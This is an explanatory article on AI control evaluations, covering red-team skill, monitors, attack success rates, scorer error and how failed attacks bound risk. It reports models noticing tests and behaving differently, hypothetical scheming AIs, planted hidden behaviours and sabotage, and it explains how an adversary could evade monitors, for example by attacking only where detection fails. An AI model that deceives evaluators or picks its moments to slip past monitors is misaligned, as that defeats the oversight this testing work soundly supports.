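# How red-team skill shapes what AI control evaluations can show

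## What a control evaluation tests and who plays the adversary

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the AI system behind them were trying to cause it. Developers need such tests because they now run AI models as agents, programs that write code, operate computers and act on the web for long stretches with little human direction. Developers place safeguards around these agents. Some limit what an agent can reach, and others monitor what it does and intervene. In a control evaluation, a red team of people or AI models plays the adversary. The term "red team" came to AI from military exercises by way of computer security.

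*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for very capable AI, describes the control evaluation as an extension of the older practice of testing against misuse. In misuse tests, the red team acts as a malicious outside user and tries to get forbidden help out of a model. In a control evaluation, the model itself plays the adversary. Testers prompt it, or train it further, to attempt some harm (or a safe imitation of it), and they observe how far it gets. The result is usually a number that depends on both how good the safeguards were and how good the red team was.

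### Why testers assume a hostile system

Evaluators can run a control evaluation without believing that the model is hostile. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what models can do, from propensity evaluations, which measure what they tend to do. Control evaluations measure whether safeguards still work when a model tries to defeat them.

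Whether a given model is hostile is a question about its propensities, and it is currently hard to answer. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), practically all useful safety assessments observe behaviour, because researchers do not understand the insides of models well enough to judge safety from them. But a hostile model would be careful about how it behaves during a test, and some models already recognise tests and act differently in them. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, describes an outside evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by the safety lab Apollo Research. The model remarked so often that it seemed to be in a test that Apollo concluded its results could not be reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims matched its developer's. Thin evidence of danger is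 not very reassuring either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak, but attributed this to the immaturity of evaluation science rather than to low risk.

A control evaluation gets round the difficulty by making hostility a premise. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) writes the relevant quantity as a conditional probability, the chance of an unacceptable outcome given that the AI will scheme (covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend). The risk from scheming is then

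P(scheming and harm) = P(scheming) × P(harm | scheming).

Suppose a developer cannot justify putting the chance that its model is scheming below one in ten. If safeguards hold the chance of harm from a scheming model to one in a hundred, the overall chance of harm from scheming is one in a thousand, and nobody has had to determine the model's intentions. Shah and colleagues borrow a similar idea from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank requires two signatures on a large transfer whether or not the clerks are honest.

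Developers used to be able to keep that conditional probability small more easily, by showing that the model was too weak to do serious harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that this argument might soon stop applying. By July 2026, Singapore AISI noted, several developers were reporting that their tests no longer ruled out high levels of risk from cyber and biological misuse. Those reports concern people misusing models, and a model that can help a skilled attacker might still be unable to do much damage alone, but these developers can no longer easily prove that.

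The standard comes from Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which argues that laboratories should adopt safety measures that prevent unacceptable outcomes even if their AIs intentionally try to subvert them. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* defends the deliberately severe assumption of a competent adversary on the ground that safeguards that work against such an adversary also work against a weaker one. It also expresses doubt that most of the actual risk comes from systems that capable.

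### The parts of a test

The test begins with an ordinary task that the developer wants the system to do, such as fixing bugs in a large codebase. The testers then define a harmful act that the system could commit while doing it. They use an imitation of the harm, such as a flaw in a program that nobody will ever run.

A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reviews the system's actions and flags suspicious ones. Shah and colleagues list several options for catching human misuse, including small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, separate language models that score its output, and human reviewers. Much the same options exist in AI control. Humans are perhaps harder to exploit, but they are generally the slowest, so they can review only a small part of what a busy system does. The test has to include that limit.

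The limit on how many actions staff can review strongly affects the result because it caps the monitor's false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions it flags. Suppose a system performs 100,000 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and staff can read 500. The testers then have to set the monitor's threshold for suspicion so that it flags no more than about 0.5% of harmless actions. Suppose the monitor flags 70% of the red team's attacks at this threshold, and that four times as many staff would allow a lower threshold at which it flags 90%. If reviewers recognise every attack they read, 30% of attacks get through with the smaller staff and 10% with the larger one, even though the monitor and the red team are the same.

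Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack attempts that succeed under stated conditions, as judged by whoever scores them. Scoring attempts correctly can be difficult. *Agentic Security* (2026), on the use of language models in security testing, describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Most were actually refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that common pattern-matching scorers recognise about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of harmless replies as successes. If 10 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, such a scorer would count 9 of them plus 297 of the 990 failures, giving a success rate of about 31% instead of 1%. In a control evaluation, missed successes are probably more worrying than false alarms, because a scorer that overlooks subtle sabotage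 makes the safeguard look better than it is.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that do not measure the same thing. Singapore AISI therefore wants evaluation reports to document the system's version and environment, the task, the success criteria and how testers drew out the model's abilities.

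A threat model states what the adversary wants, what it knows, what it can do and what resources it has. For a human criminal, it might describe a lone fraudster with an ordinary account and a week to spare. In a control evaluation, the adversary is an AI system already working inside an organisation, so the threat model has to cover details like which files the system can open and whether it has read a description of the monitor. The threat model also contains assumptions about the organisation, which can be wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. If an evaluation assumes full coverage, it may be testing a safeguard the company doesn't have.

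### People and models as red teams

A control evaluation may need a red team to stand in for the AI system because the system, left alone, would probably just do the task. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* defines a trusted model as one whose behaviour in the evaluation is representative of its behaviour in deployment in every respect that matters for safety. Such a model can be tested without a stand-in. An untrusted model could be far more dangerous in deployment than it appears in the evaluation, so the red team has to approximate its worst behaviour.

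The red team supplies an attack policy, the rule an adversary uses to decide when and how to act harmfully. Attacking at every opportunity is one such policy, but usually a poor one, because harmful actions are much easier to hide in some tasks than in others.

People can devise the adversary's policy. Shah and colleagues describe a human red team that controls every untrusted model in the scenario and tries to cause a safety violation. The team uses its own judgement in place of the hostile system's to decide what to attack and when, and to predict what the monitor will notice. Human planners may be a fair substitute for a system that plans better than present models do when told to attack, which is useful if the safeguards are meant to stay in use with later models. They are a worse substitute for a system's speed or its capacity to work on thousands of tasks at once.

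The other kind of red team is an AI model that testers have prompted or trained to attack. Often it is the same model that the developer plans to deploy, so it can represent a hostile version of that model with the same knowledge and typical mistakes. However, it may not attack as well as it could. Because models are trained to refuse harmful requests, it may attempt sabotage with less than full effort or lack the practice that a determined adversary would have had. How much of its ability appears in the test depends on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools, training or extra computation to bring out that ability.

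Singapore AISI describes the best current red-teaming as a combination of manual and automated attacks. For example, a person may choose the strategy while a model carries it out. Shah and colleagues advise keeping the red team separate from the developers of the safeguards so that the two don't share blind spots, and suggest outside partners as one way to do this. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about how independent the field is.

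### Four ingredients of skill

Calling a red team skilled conflates four things that can vary separately: its knowledge of the defence, its ability, its effort and its chances to try again.

A red team that knows the defence knows what the monitor looks for, how suspicious an action must be before a person sees it, and what happens afterwards. It can then prepare an adaptive attack, one designed or revised to defeat the particular defence under test, without having to guess how that defence works.

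*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (successfully showing it). This distinction makes control evaluations difficult because the tester needs to know the attacker's competence but observes only its performance. The attacker also needs more than one ability. For example, a model may be good at planting a flaw in a program but bad at making the flaw look like an honest mistake.

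Effort is the time, money and computation that go into the attack, and testers are often short of it. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than a developer's own team. Outside testers face even tighter limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that they sometimes had days where they once had weeks, and often shared a single access point whose usage caps ruled out large or thorough evaluations.

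Another factor is how many attempts the attacker gets and what it learns from each. In one large competition, which Singapore AISI cites, contestants found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 AI products, presumably in large part because they could fail and try again. An AI system at work in a company could be worse placed than those contestants if one detected attempt leads to its shutdown, or better placed if it meets thousands of similar tasks and nobody connects the failures. The threat model has to specify which of these situations the test imitates.

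Testers can partly make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. Shah and colleagues propose compensating for limited red-team effort by giving the team full knowledge of the safeguards, or by loosening the thresholds so that the system is easier to attack. However, there is no obvious way to tell how much extra work a set of documents can replace, and neither documents nor time will help much if the team cannot write convincing sabotage.

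### One number, two explanations

If one attack in a hundred gets through during a test, a hostile system could still succeed more often than that. Shah and colleagues call it naive to assume otherwise about misuse, since a real adversary may try harder, and they add that some unknown method of attack might have worked where the known ones failed. Singapore AISI likewise says that the worst behaviour testers find in a safety assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst that is possible.

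*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the strength of a red-team result as evidence depends on how well the procedure discriminates between the hypotheses in question, not on how often its attacks succeed. The red team's skill affects how well it can do this. Suppose a sound safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attacks by a skilled adversary, and a flawed one stops only 60. If a skilled red team made 100 attempts and only one succeeded, that would all but rule out the flawed safeguard, which would let about 40 through. A clumsy red team might get one attack in 100 past the sound safeguard and two past the flawed one, so a single success by that team would be unsurprising with either. A developer who deployed on the strength of that result might have the flawed safeguard, which fails to stop four in ten attacks by a skilled adversary.

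## From a measured success rate to a claim about the strongest adversary

For the flawed safeguard in that example, the skilled adversary's 40% success rate and the clumsy one's 2% are both correct. An attack success rate describes how one adversary performs against one safeguard, so it can change when either of them does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists several factors that can significantly influence the outcome of a red-team test: who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they have and which tools the model can use.

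Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another, and themselves, in 21 scenarios. In a scenario where the attacker tries to extract a password, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in only 3. In another, where the attacker forges a review score to get a paper accepted, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 battles and Opus in none. The researchers also replayed messages that had worked. These worked again in 67% of trials against the original target, but in only 12% against a different target. A red team that reuses an old attack on a new safeguard may therefore get a low success rate mainly because the attack was built for a different target.

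### The maximum over attack policies

A developer deciding whether to rely on a safeguard would like a figure that does not depend on which red team it happened to hire. The natural candidate is the success rate of the best attack that the real adversary could make. Let S be the safeguard, and let Π be the set of all attack policies that the real adversary could carry out under the threat model. The worst-case risk is

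R(S) = max P(harm | S, π), taken over every policy π in Π.

A red team tries only some of these policies. The best one it tries cannot have a higher success probability than the best one in Π, so its success probability is a lower bound on R(S). It is also an upper bound only if the testers have a separate reason to think the policy they found is about as good as the best one in Π.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) set out this logic for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering an image slightly. They say that the error rate under any particular attack tends to underestimate the true worst case, and they call the gap the model's "obscurity" to that attack. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation but 0% under a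 stronger one.

Testers can estimate how a system does on average by drawing a few hundred random cases and taking the mean. But Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this does not work for the worst case. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an adversary who understands the system might go straight to one.

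The lower bound requires the tested policies to belong to Π, so a red team with access that the real system would never have could overstate the risk. The bound also applies to a policy's true probability of success, which a test only estimates. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give the example of 75 successes in 150 trials, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

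### A project that takes five actions

Differences in skill matter more when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a harmful project takes five actions and ends if the monitor catches any of them. If each action independently escapes notice with probability m, the attacker finishes with probability m⁵.

| Attacker | Chance of catching each action | Finishes unnoticed if detections are independent | Finishes unnoticed if the monitor catches all five actions or none |
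|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 1% | 40% |
| Middling | 30% | 17% | 70% |
| Skilled | 10% | 59% | 90% |

In the independent case, a developer that tolerates a 5% chance of an unnoticed project would approve this safeguard after hiring the weak attacker and reject it after hiring either of the others. To pass, the monitor must catch at least about 45% of actions, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Small errors in the per-action rate also grow over five steps. If the monitor catches 55% of the weak attacker's actions rather than 60%, that attacker's chance of finishing rises from 1.0% to 1.8%.

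Independence is a strong assumption. The same attacker is hiding the same kind of harm from the same monitor, so a miss on the first action probably makes a miss on the second more likely. The last column of the table gives the extreme case, in which even the weak attacker is far over the tolerance. For an intermediate case, suppose the monitor catches 80% of the weak attacker's actions in three-quarters of projects and none in the rest, perhaps because those projects use a programming language it works poorly on. The average catch rate is still 60%, but the attacker finishes about 25% of the time. An attacker who can identify the projects where the monitor catches nothing will attempt only those and finish every time.

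Correlation can also help the defender. If a slightly odd action makes reviewers look harder at later ones, the attacker's chance of finishing falls below the figure that assumes independence. But the skilled attacker still finishes at least half of its projects whatever the pattern, because five 10% chances of detection add up to at most 50%. For the other two attackers, per-action catch rates alone are not enough to judge the safeguard, so testers have to run whole projects from start to finish.

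### What a success rate estimates

Developers also compare success rates with each other, for example to decide whether a new monitor is better than the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. Testers have to specify three things before that probability has a definite meaning:

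- The success criteria determine which outcomes count as successful attacks.
- The distribution of goals describes the range of harms that attackers attempt, and how often each comes up.
- The conditions cover the attacker's method, information, resources and constraints.

The framework was designed for jailbreaks, but it applies fairly directly to control evaluations. Under the success criteria, a planted flaw might count only if it gets through code review. The distribution of goals would be the mix of tasks and sabotage attempts, and the conditions would include what the attacker knows about the monitor and how many alarms staff can read.

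A comparison then has to meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it had. Measurement validity means that each measured rate accurately reflects the probability it is meant to estimate.

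Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons fail one or the other requirement. They give examples from well-cited jailbreaking studies but don't count how many studies go wrong. In one study, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. The researchers drew 392 responses per request for the new attack and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but drew only one response per request for the established one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses have a 98% chance of including at least one success.

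A measured success rate can also be invalid because some of the goals tested are harmless. Another study tested models on 160 supposedly harmful requests, including some for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, complying with only one would clearly break the relevant policy. A high success rate on requests like these partly measures how willing a model is to answer harmless questions.

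A measurement that meets both requirements still does not give the worst-case risk, R(S), because it covers only the attack method used. The same red team could have a true success rate of 3% against each of two safeguards whose values of R(S) differ enormously.

### Retries without a better attack

Chouldechova and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of extra tries from the effect of the attack. They sent 100 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling configurations that varied widely in how random they made the output. They drew 49 responses to each request under each configuration. Single responses succeeded about 20% of the time under all but the most random configurations. But when a request counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the success rate rose steadily with randomness.

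This happened because randomness spread the chances of success over more requests. Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% with one try and still 20% with 49. If every request instead has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try, the rate with one try is again 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries. The average success rate of a single attempt therefore poorly predicts what a persistent attacker could achieve.

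In a further test, the team simply sent Llama 2 7B each of the 160 requests 50 times at high randomness and got a success rate of 83%. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The team concedes that the judges differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Some of the 83% may also be judging error, because very random output is often garbled. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent a Llama 2 model 50 unaltered requests 100 times each, at a more ordinary level of randomness. The success rate was 100% according to a judge that only checked for refusal phrases and 50% according to a stricter one.

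### Averaging attacks or taking the best

Testers who try several attacks also have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose that a red team tries two attacks on equal numbers of two kinds of task, with these success rates:

| | Coding tasks | Data tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40% | 0% |
| Attack B | 0% | 20% |

The average success rate across both attacks and all tasks is 15%. Attack A, the better of the two overall, succeeds 20% of the time. An adversary who uses the better attack for each kind of task succeeds 30% of the time, and one who can also wait for a coding task succeeds 40% of the time. The 40% figure is the relevant one for a hostile system that chooses when to act, because that choice is part of its attack policy.

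For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend a measure like the 30% figure, which takes the most damaging attack on each example and then averages over examples. They say the best single attack often comes close to this in practice. The average across attackers can be much further off. In Jain and colleagues' tournament, attackers succeeded against Opus in 7.9% of battles on average, but the best attacker succeeded in 15 of its 105, or 14%. Together, the three attackers found 25 successful inputs against Opus, all different, but they used three times as many battles as the best attacker alone. Some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts rather than the variety of attackers.

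Taking the best result also introduces bias, because the top score is often partly due to luck. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and the team tries each one 50 times, the highest measured rate will average about 17%. The team can correct for this by running the winning attack again on fresh tasks. Jain and colleagues reran the scenarios in which they had first seen the largest differences. The success rate fell from 60% to 50% against Opus in the password scenario, and from 53% to 43% against Gemini in the forged-score scenario. Choosing the scenarios with the largest differences could explain drops of that size, but so could ordinary variation in samples this small.

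### When the judge is wrong

Every success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

tα + f(1 − α).

They use it to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ. Both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But if the judge has t = 76% and f = 16% on the first system, and t = 90% and f = 30% on the second, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They cite a real case in which Claude 2.1 had a safe way of responding that two judges often mistook for compliance.

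Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge generally overstates low rates and understates high ones. With t = 90% and f = 30%, the crossover is at 75%. Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

The faulty scorer described earlier, which turned a true rate of 1% into a measured 30.6%, had these error rates, and the formula recovers the 1%. But the formula needs very accurate inputs. If the testers thought f was 29%, they would get 2.6%, and if they thought it was 31%, they would get a negative number. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge like this and a measured rate of 30%, testers would need about 200 human-labelled examples to get a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of about that width is far too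 wide to check a 5% tolerance.

The correction also requires the judge's error rates for the specific attack, which can vary a great deal between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Of eight attacks, it had the highest success rate under the refusal-phrase judge (96.0%) and the lowest under the stricter one (2.7%). When they read the final responses from one model, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found that the resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks.

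Using several automated judges does not reliably correct their errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with human labels on 6,642 responses to attacks. On samples balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and for some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. They would presumably do better on a typical mix, because the study included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals. But flagged responses are the ones counted in a success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest after the researchers removed the estimated false positives. That attack made a very large number of attempts, each of which gave the judge another chance to err. If a judge miscounts 1% of failures as successes,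 there is about a 39% chance that it will report at least one success in 50 independent attempts against a perfectly safe system.

Judging errors can also change which safeguard looks best. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, including false ones planted by an attacker. One defence seemed useless when a scorer looked for the attacker's answer anywhere in the text, with 60 successful attacks in 100 both with and without it. A language model that judged whether the system endorsed the false answer counted 35 successes without the defence and 11 with it. The defended system had often mentioned the false answer to reject it.

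Control evaluations have some advantage here because testers choose the harm and can often check for it directly, for example by running a program to see whether a planted flaw works. The remaining errors may then be mostly successes that the scorer missed, which testers can't find by reviewing the cases it flagged. If a scorer never raises a false alarm but recognises only half of all successful sabotage, a measured success rate of 3% means a true rate of 6%. A safeguard that seemed to meet the 5% tolerance would then fail it, even against the attacker used in the test.

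## What a failed attack proves

Suppose a red team attacks a safeguard 300 times, the scorer makes no mistakes, and every attack fails. The measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), and less often at any higher rate. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

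If an attack fails in all n attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate p comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths or even no complications from endoscopic operations. A surgeon with 60 uneventful operations can rule out a complication rate above about 5%, but cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

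The limit covers only the range of attacks that the team sampled from. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. The 3/n rule uses only the number of patients. For a red team, 300 failed attempts to hide flaws in code put no limit on the success rate of attacks that corrupt test data. Even within the range that the team sampled from, an average success rate just under 1% could mean that one kind of attack in 110 always works and the team happened not to draw it. The worst-case risk R(S) would then be 100%.

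### Adding the attacker's skill

The 3/n rule gives the same limit for 300 failures by novices as for 300 by experts. Kaur brings skill into the calculation by asking how often the same red team would have failed against a weak safeguard. Treat a whole campaign as one trial. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds if the safeguard is weak, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the safeguard is strong. A weak safeguard then survives the campaign with probability 1 − q₁, and a strong one with probability 1 − q₀. By Bayes' rule, a failed campaign changes the odds that the safeguard is weak as follows:

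odds after = odds before × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

The fraction is a likelihood ratio. Doctors calculate the same ratio for a negative test result by dividing the chance of a negative in people with the disease by the chance in people without it. A ratio of 1 means the test is uninformative, as *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* explains. For a successful campaign, the ratio is q₁/q₀.

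The table applies these formulas to three teams, starting each time from even odds that the safeguard is weak. The rates are illustrative, not measured from real teams.

| | Chance of beating a weak safeguard (q₁) | Chance of beating a strong safeguard (q₀) | Probability of weakness after a failed campaign | Probability of weakness after a successful campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled team | 5% | 2% | 49% | 71% |
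| Skilled team | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Team that beats everything | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The unskilled team's failure is almost no evidence that a safeguard is good, because this team nearly always fails. It would take about 70 such failures to provide as much evidence as one failure by the skilled team. The unskilled team's successes are much stronger evidence, so a developer can use an inexpert red team mainly to learn that a safeguard is bad.

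A failure is informative mainly when q₁, the team's chance of beating weak safeguards, is close to 100%. If the skilled team beat 99% of weak safeguards instead of 90%, the likelihood ratio of its failure would fall from 0.11 to 0.011. If it still beat 90% of weak safeguards but never beat strong ones, the ratio would fall only to 0.10.

A red team's results help distinguish a weak safeguard from a strong one only if they differ between the two, a property called discrimination. A team that beats everything lacks discrimination, though it may look the most impressive. It might beat everything because the testers gave it a power that the real system would lack, such as switching off the monitor. Chouldechova and colleagues questioned whether success rates are comparable, but the lack of discrimination remains a problem even if testers measure the rate perfectly. Kaur measures the discrimination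 of a failed campaign in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the safeguard is weak. The skilled team's failure provides 3.17 bits and the unskilled team's about 0.04. Five failures in a row by a team that beats 90% of weak safeguards and 85% of strong ones provide only 2.92 bits.

Mixed results work the same way, with each success and each failure multiplying the odds of a flaw by its own factor. The clumsy red team described at the start got about 1% of attacks past a sound safeguard and 2% past a flawed one. If the attempts are independent, one success in 100 multiplies the odds of a flaw by 2 × (0.98/0.99)⁹⁹, or about 0.73. A developer who began at even odds should still see a 42% chance of a flaw.

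How much evidence is enough depends on the starting odds and on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that deploying with a weak safeguard would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Under Kaur's rule, a developer should deploy only if the odds that the safeguard is weak are 1 to 100 or lower. A developer who starts at even odds would need three failed campaigns by the skilled team, or about 150 by the unskilled one, to reach that threshold. A developer who starts 90% sure that the safeguard is weak will be at 50% after one failed campaign by the skilled team.

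### Fixed lists of prompts

Most of Kaur's paper concerns passive benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts that testers don't adapt to the model's replies. Here the competing hypotheses are two rates of harmful output, such as one in 1,000 prompts and one in 2,000. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, a model with the higher rate would produce no harmful output 59.4% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so if the two rates were equally likely before the test, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

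The same 520 prompts are much more useful for common harms. If the competing rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result reduces the probability of the worse rate from 50% to 7%. Kaur adds that, at these rates, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as exactly one harmful output in the 520. One harmful output would also favour the better model, because the worse one would average about five.

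The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. To cut the odds of the worse rate tenfold, testers need 458 clean prompts if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is one in a thousand, and 460,514 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical ceiling and concludes that evidence about the rarest harms must come from sources other than larger benchmarks. One possible source is a more discriminating test, such as an attack campaign by the skilled team. At a harm rate of one in a thousand, one failed campaign by that team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts.

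Kaur also audited eight test suites, which had between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven were large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. For a 0.1% harm rate, that standard requires 2,995 prompts, more than any suite had. Comparing two models was harder still. If their harm rates were 1% and 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranged from 15% to 59%, depending on the suite.

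The audit assessed the suites' size, since Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite. Two of the suites don't test for harmful output. XSTest measures whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench, the largest of the eight, consists of multiple-choice questions.

Testers can learn more from a short list of prompts if they estimate how likely each one is to produce harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated these probabilities, even when they were tiny, and found that the highest ones grow predictably with the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. This avoids part of Kaur's limit, which applies to counts of zero. But the method assumes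 that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and a hostile system that chooses when to cause harm would violate that assumption.

### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the trials are independent. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each based on the last, has run only one trial. A second trial must start from the beginning with a different operator or random seed, and without access to what was learned in the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting every probe as a trial.

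The correction can be large even in ordinary tests. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses by putting the same 350 prompts to several models under several conditions. Responses to the same prompt tended to be alike, so the full set provided only about as much information as 1,716 independent responses.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that every one of a set of correlated attempts fails. Suppose red teams differ in their strategies, their average success rate is 1%, and the correlation between attempts by the same team is 0.1. The chance that all 300 attempts by one team fail is then about 72%, compared with 5% if the attempts were independent. With the same correlation, 300 failures by one team rule out only average success rates above roughly 9%.

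Shared blind spots especially weaken the evidence from a skilled team. Suppose one in 20 weak safeguards has a flaw that nobody on the team would think to look for, and the team beats the other 19 often enough to keep its overall success rate at 90%. Three failed campaigns would then reduce the odds of weakness by a factor of about 15, instead of 729. Further failures would start to raise the odds again, because this team should occasionally beat even a strong safeguard, and a long run of failures begins to suggest that the team is missing something.

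This problem can also affect a set of different tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers challenged Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming. They objected, among other things, that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.

### Measuring the red team

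The formula also needs values for q₁ and q₀, which evaluators rarely have. Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, meaning a test on a case that evaluators already know to be bad. In a control evaluation, that case could be a safeguard that the developers deliberately weakened without telling the red team how.

A small trial gives only a rough estimate of q₁. If the team beats the weakened safeguard in 18 of 20 campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 68% to 99%. Assuming even prior odds that the real safeguard is weak and a q₀ of 10%, a failed campaign against it would lower the probability that it is weak to between 1% and 26%, depending on where q₁ falls in that interval.

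The positive control also has to resemble the weaknesses that might exist. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and sent an AI investigator to find them. It succeeded in 22% of runs with the least helpful set of tools and 58% with the best. Even with the best tools, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The investigator succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, which, given the 58% overall rate, implies only about 31% on models trained on example conversations. A developer who used only the easier models as controls would overestimate what a failed search proves.

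Every model in that experiment had something to find, so the experiment can't be used to estimate q₀. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for human auditors. At one threshold, the auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones, so when they didn't flag a project, the odds that it was sabotaged fell only to about 0.71 times their previous value. Such measurements need many cases of both kinds, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lacked.

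Kaur considers q₀ harder to estimate than q₁, because evaluators need a case that they know to be acceptable. With safeguards, whether a case is acceptable is usually what is in dispute. Evaluators can instead assume a high q₀, which is cautious because it makes a failure weaker evidence.

Scoring errors affect both rates. If a scorer misses half of the skilled team's successes, q₁ falls from 90% to 45% and q₀ from 10% to 5%. A recorded failure then leaves a 37% chance that the safeguard is weak, instead of 10%. *Agentic Security* describes an avoidable error in which some automated tests record "attack failed" when the scorer could not reach a verdict. This happens most with the most evasive and severe responses.

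### A system that recognises the test

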